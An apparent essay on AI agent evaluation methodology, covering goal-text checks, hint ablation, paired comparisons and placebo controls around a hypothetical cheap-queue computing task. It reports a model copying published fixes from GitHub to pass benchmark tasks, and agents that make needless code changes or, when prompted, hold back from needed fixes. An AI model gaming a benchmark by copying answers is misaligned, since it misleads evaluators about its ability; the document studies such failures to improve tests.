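The evaluators should write the check before the goal text, because the text has to match it. For the queue task, a script could compare the output files with known correct ones and read the finishing time and the total charge. It could count a run as cheap if the charge is within 10 percent of the lowest the evaluators know how to achieve. The script should ignore which queue the agent used, since the agent may have saved as much by requesting fewer processors. The evaluators should first test the script on the night-queue solution, a different cheap solution, and a bad one, such as canceling half the jobs.

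In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) report how often a task's text and its check disagree in CyberGym, a security test in which an agent must crash a faulty program but not the repaired version. They judged the materials inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 110 of these, the description and the listed repair concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In another 205, a flaw that fits the description remains in the repaired program, so an agent can do what the text asks and still fail because it crashes both versions.

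Ding and Wu also examined one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. It passed 90.0 percent of the tasks with no apparent inconsistency but only 63.6 percent of the 110 tasks with the wrong description, though those tasks may also be harder. In some of its passes, the model triggered an unintended flaw. Its overall pass rate falls from 85.3 to 78.8 percent if a pass requires evidence that it triggered the intended one. An AI model made many of these judgments, and Ding and Wu say that the verdicts on which flaw GLM-5.3 triggered still need independent checking. Still, evaluators comparing CyberGym results with and without the description should know that the description states the wrong goal on some tasks.

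Once the check is final, evaluators can go through the prompt and keep whatever the check uses. For the queue task, that means the deadline, the correct output, the lowest total charge and the limit on affecting other users. They also keep general permission to act, so that the agent doesn't hold back out of caution. They label the other clauses with terms such as "subgoal", "order", "fact" or "tool".

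A program can catch some leaked hints. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) excludes any task whose text contains a line of code added by the reference fix, a rule that removed six tasks. This rule misses sentences that describe the fix in different words. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) rewrites the text to remove specific hints about the fix and reduce each bug to something a user could observe, such as two ways of calculating a quantity that give different results.

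### Checking that the goal survived

One way to test the goal text is to have a fresh copy of the agent read it and state in its own words what would count as success. That copy should not go on to do the task, because writing out the goal might help it. Evaluators can also ask a copy to choose the successful outcome from a list like this:

- All the jobs finished correctly by Friday morning, at the lowest charge available.
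- Half the jobs finished, and the bill was half as large.
- All the jobs finished on Saturday, at a very low charge.
- All the jobs finished cheaply and on time, but another user's work was delayed.
- All the jobs finished on time, at the standard price.

None of these outcomes mentions a queue or a saved file, so the list doesn't reveal the method. But it reminds the agent of the limits, so choosing is easier than restating. A copy that guesses will also be right one time in five, so evaluators should use several lists with different wrong answers.

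The other test is whether a competent person who has seen only the instruction knows what is wanted. Dan and colleagues had engineers review and correct instructions, then gave each corrected instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. They kept the correction only if the second engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This test is demanding because the engineer has to solve the task as well as understand it. For the queue task, it would be enough to ask people who use shared machines what they would hand in and how they would expect it to be judged, even if they don't know how to lower the bill. If two of them would hand in different things and the check accepts only one, the text is underspecified.

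An agent that passes these tests may still forget the goal during a long run, so evaluators also need to read the records of failed runs. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) did this for small models on ten CyberGym tasks. In almost every run they examined, including failures, the agent named the faulty function and correctly explained the flaw. The unsuccessful agents knew what to look for but couldn't turn the explanation into an input that crashed the program.

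### Removing one kind of help at a time

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove information from prompts for a different reason, which is to study whether agents ask for what is missing. But their way of sorting the results also suits a hint ablation. They delete one or two pieces of information, run the agent several times and put each shortened prompt into one of four classes:

| Result over repeated runs | Their term | Possible meaning in a hint ablation |
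|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | Benign | The agent can supply the missing piece |
| Sometimes succeeds | Divergent | The agent finds or guesses it some of the time |
| Always fails | Outcome-critical | The agent needed a hint, or part of the goal is gone |
| Always reaches the same wrong result, which fits the new text | New task | The deletion changed the goal |

Of 233 shortened prompts for office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 were new tasks. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" is shortened to "find all users", an agent can follow the new instruction perfectly and still fail the original task's check. Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" can be worse than deleting it, because agents often make a confident wrong guess.

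Hints can also substitute for each other. Suppose the queue agent will find the night queue given either the queue's name or the location of the price list. Removing only one hint from the full prompt changes nothing, so an evaluator might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both could make the agent fail. Evaluators should therefore also test each kind of hint by adding it alone to the goal-only instruction.

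A plan should be removed all at once, not one step at a time, because the agent may follow the remaining steps. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. Removing the whole plan lowered success, although the agents still followed parts of it without being told to. An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. When the researchers removed only the step of reproducing the bug, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 cases. Its lower success rate therefore doesn't show how much it needed the instruction to reproduce the bug.

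Rearranging a prompt can change an agent's behavior even if the content stays the same. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the same written guidance in a single file and in a short main file that pointed to others. Both versions had the same task scope, required output, exact thresholds, success check, model and time limit. Over 82 tasks, agents opened an average of 1.18 guidance files or other resources per run with the single file and 3.85 with the split version. They succeeded in 172 of 410 runs with the single file and 189 of 410 with the split version, a difference that could be due to chance. An experiment that removes a hint and also reorganizes the prompt would mix the effects of the two changes.

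*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* avoids that problem by writing each section of its guidance to stand alone, then deleting whole sections. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach for demonstrations, adding one worked example to otherwise comparable guidance.

### Hints outside the prompt

An agent can also find hints in file names, tool descriptions, old logs and anything else it can open. The queue agent might find a script called "move_to_night_queue.sh", or a command whose help page says "use this for cheaper overnight work". Deleting the same hint from the prompt would then make little difference.

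Such help is easy to leave in by accident. In one of the tasks that García-Carrasco and colleagues used, the supplied files included a working copy of the faulty program. In 27 of 36 runs, the agent used it to test inputs before submitting them. It couldn't do this in the other nine tasks. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, one strong model had copied the published fix word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. Dan and colleagues report that the model solved only 237 of those tasks with the site blocked. They also removed the projects' version history, where an agent could have found the fix.

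Evaluators shouldn't remove everything helpful, though. If the real computing center has a price list, the list should stay where it was in every version, because the agent could have read it in the unprompted run and finding it is part of the agent's unaided ability. Evaluators should remove any script they left behind while preparing the test, and if it was there during the unprompted run, they should repeat that run without it.

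### A worked experiment

Suppose the evaluators prepare 100 different sets of computing jobs and give each set to a fresh copy of the agent under five versions of the prompt. The first version has the same deadline, output requirement and permissions as the goal-only instruction, and leaves out only the request for a low charge. Each later version adds something to the one before. The results, which are invented, are:

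| Version of the prompt | Cheap completions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unprompted: no mention of cost | 4 |
| Goal only: also asks for the lowest total charge | 31 |
| Also lists the subgoals: compare prices, save each job's state, move the job | 58 |
| Also names the night queue and the command for moving jobs | 83 |
| Also includes a demonstration | 92 |

Without a supplied plan, the agent could lower the bill in 31 of 100 cases within its budget. If the four unprompted successes are among those 31, then in the other 27 the agent could lower the bill when asked but didn't do so unprompted. An evaluator who used the 92 instead would count 88 such cases, including 61 where the agent succeeded only with extra help.

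Even the 27 cases don't all show that the agent didn't care about saving money. The request for the lowest charge draws attention to cost and implies that the charge can vary. An agent that generally prefers cheap solutions might not have noticed that these jobs cost anything. The evaluators could test this with a version that adds only "The project's account pays for these jobs". If cheap completions rose from 4 to 25, the agent would seem to care about cost once it noticed it, although it might have read the sentence as a request to save money.

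The evaluators should also sort the 69 failures with the goal-only instruction by whether the agent understood the goal. Suppose that in nine of them, the agent thought it could skip the less important jobs to save money. Those nine show that it misread the goal, not that it was unable to lower the bill. The evaluators should report 31 successes, 9 misreadings and 60 failures in which the agent understood the goal. If the agent had understood every time, it would have succeeded in between 31 and 40 cases.

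The evaluators could then clarify the text and repeat all 100 cases with every version. Repeating only the nine cases would give the agent an extra attempt at those. Clarifying the text might shrink the gain from the subgoals, because an agent that follows listed steps for every job is less likely to skip one. Up to nine of the 27 extra successes in the third row could have come from skipping fewer jobs.

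### Comparing the same cases in pairs

Because the agent gets the same 100 cases each time, the evaluators can count how many change from failure to success and how many change back. Suppose adding the demonstration turns 12 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. If the demonstration made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 28 tries. If the changes were 21 and 12, the net gain would still be nine, but a split at least that uneven would occur about once in six tries.

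A single run of each case can mislead, because agents don't always behave the same way. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found 34 bugs that an agent using GPT-5 mini fixed without the standard plan but not with it. When they repeated the runs, the difference held for only four of them.

Repeated runs of one case don't count as separate cases, however. If the evaluators run each of the 100 cases five times, they still have 100 cases, and a few unusual ones could affect all five runs. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* deals with this by running each combination of task, model and prompt three times and taking the majority result. All three runs agreed in 93.4 percent of combinations. In one paired comparison of prompts, guidance with examples turned 20 failures into successes and 19 successes into failures, so it had no clear effect overall.

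### Controls

The gain from a hint doesn't show why the hint helped. Five additional versions of the queue task could help explain it:

| Control | Version for the queue task | What a result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo text | Instructions for booking a meeting room, as long as the subgoals | If success rises as much as with the subgoals, their information wasn't what helped |
| Wrong hint | "The large-memory queue is cheaper", when it costs more | An agent that checks the price and finds the night queue probably didn't need the true hint |
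| Demonstration from another task | A log of somebody reducing storage costs | If it helps as much as the night-queue log, the agent needed the format or a reminder of the aim, not the plan |
| The agent's own plan | A plan that the agent writes from the goal-only text before starting | If it helps as much as the evaluators' subgoals, the agent could have supplied them itself |
| Nothing to find | All the queues charge the same | An agent that moves the jobs anyway is following a habit or a cue in the prompt |

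Placebo text should resemble the hint in more than length. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) tests messages that tell an agent whether its check really detects the reported bug. Its control message has the same structure, length and forcefulness, but only reminds the agent that a passing check may cover just part of the problem. Any extra benefit from the real message must then come from what it says about the check.

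A placebo can hurt performance, although GPT-4 did no worse when one replaced the notes in the household examples. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) studies models that read several proposed solutions before answering. When a placebo replaces these with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy still falls by much of the same amount. More than half of the wrong answers, 104 of 192, matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. If the evaluators had compared hints only with this placebo, a useless hint could have seemed helpful just because it did less harm.

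Wrong hints also occur naturally. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that people who report software bugs often include a guess about the cause, and that agents frequently follow a wrong guess. It includes tasks with plausible but false explanations to test whether the agent will trust what it observes instead. If the queue agent follows the false statement and uses the large-memory queue, that would show that it tends to believe the prompt. Its success with the true hint would then be weak evidence that it could have found the night queue by itself, although it may still have been able to.

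A demonstration from another task can also mislead an agent that copies examples closely, as the household agents did, so a fall in success doesn't show that the agent needed the night-queue plan. When the agent writes its own plan, the writing time has to count toward the same budget. If that plan doesn't help, this is only weak evidence that the agent lacked the idea, as with self-written skills.

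### When nothing is there to find

The last control is useful because most tests reward an agent for acting. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The correct response was to leave the code alone, but the agents made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. In its test with repaired code, AISLE found a similar tendency to report flaws that weren't there.

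The wording made a large difference. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which each agent left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug already fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug already fixed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix incomplete | GPT-5.4 mini, fix incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Also says to reproduce the bug first | 65.5 | 47.5 | not tested | not tested |
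| Also says to change nothing if there is nothing to fix | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help. They did much better when the prompt also presented leaving the code alone as an acceptable result, but they then wrongly left it alone more often when the existing fix was incomplete. The added sentence seems to have made them more reluctant to act in general, as well as better at leaving finished work alone.

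For the queue task, the goal text should specify what to do if the agent finds no saving, for example "If you cannot lower the charge, finish the jobs and say so". This instruction is part of the goal because a grader needs it to judge the case where all prices are equal. It may also make the agent give up sooner, so it should appear in every version that asks for a low charge. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake its effect for that of a hint.

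### Practice without the plan

A reasonable objection to relying on the 31 is that a bare prompt can understate ability. When psychologists test people, they usually explain the task and let them practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Andrew Lampinen with pointing out that comparisons are uneven if people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get none. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tried to make the comparison fair by giving people only one test question each, with no practice. It concedes that this was somewhat contrived and doesn't reflect how people normally learn from instructions. The models in that study largely matched people when given examples but fell short without them.

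The objection is part of a more general warning against assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls this assumption "auxiliary oversight". Something else may cause the failure, as when a student can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. The queue agent might fail because it doesn't know the scheduler's command format, which is unrelated to its ability to find a cheaper queue.

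Evaluators can deal with much of this by giving the agent general practice that leaves out the plan. On a machine where every queue costs the same, the agent could submit some short jobs, check on them, read the scheduler's manual and see how a script grades the results. It could also practice improving a different result, such as finishing a set of jobs as early as possible. It would then know the commands and understand that a better result earns a better score. Practice in saving and restarting jobs would be a hint, because it would reveal one of the subgoals.

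Suppose practice raises cheap completions with the goal-only instruction from 31 to 45. The 45 would better estimate what the agent can do once it is used to the system, and the 14 extra successes wouldn't depend on a supplied plan. But if the agent had no practice before the unprompted run, the 31 is still the right figure for explaining what it did there. To use the 45, the evaluators would have to repeat the unprompted run with an agent that had also practiced.
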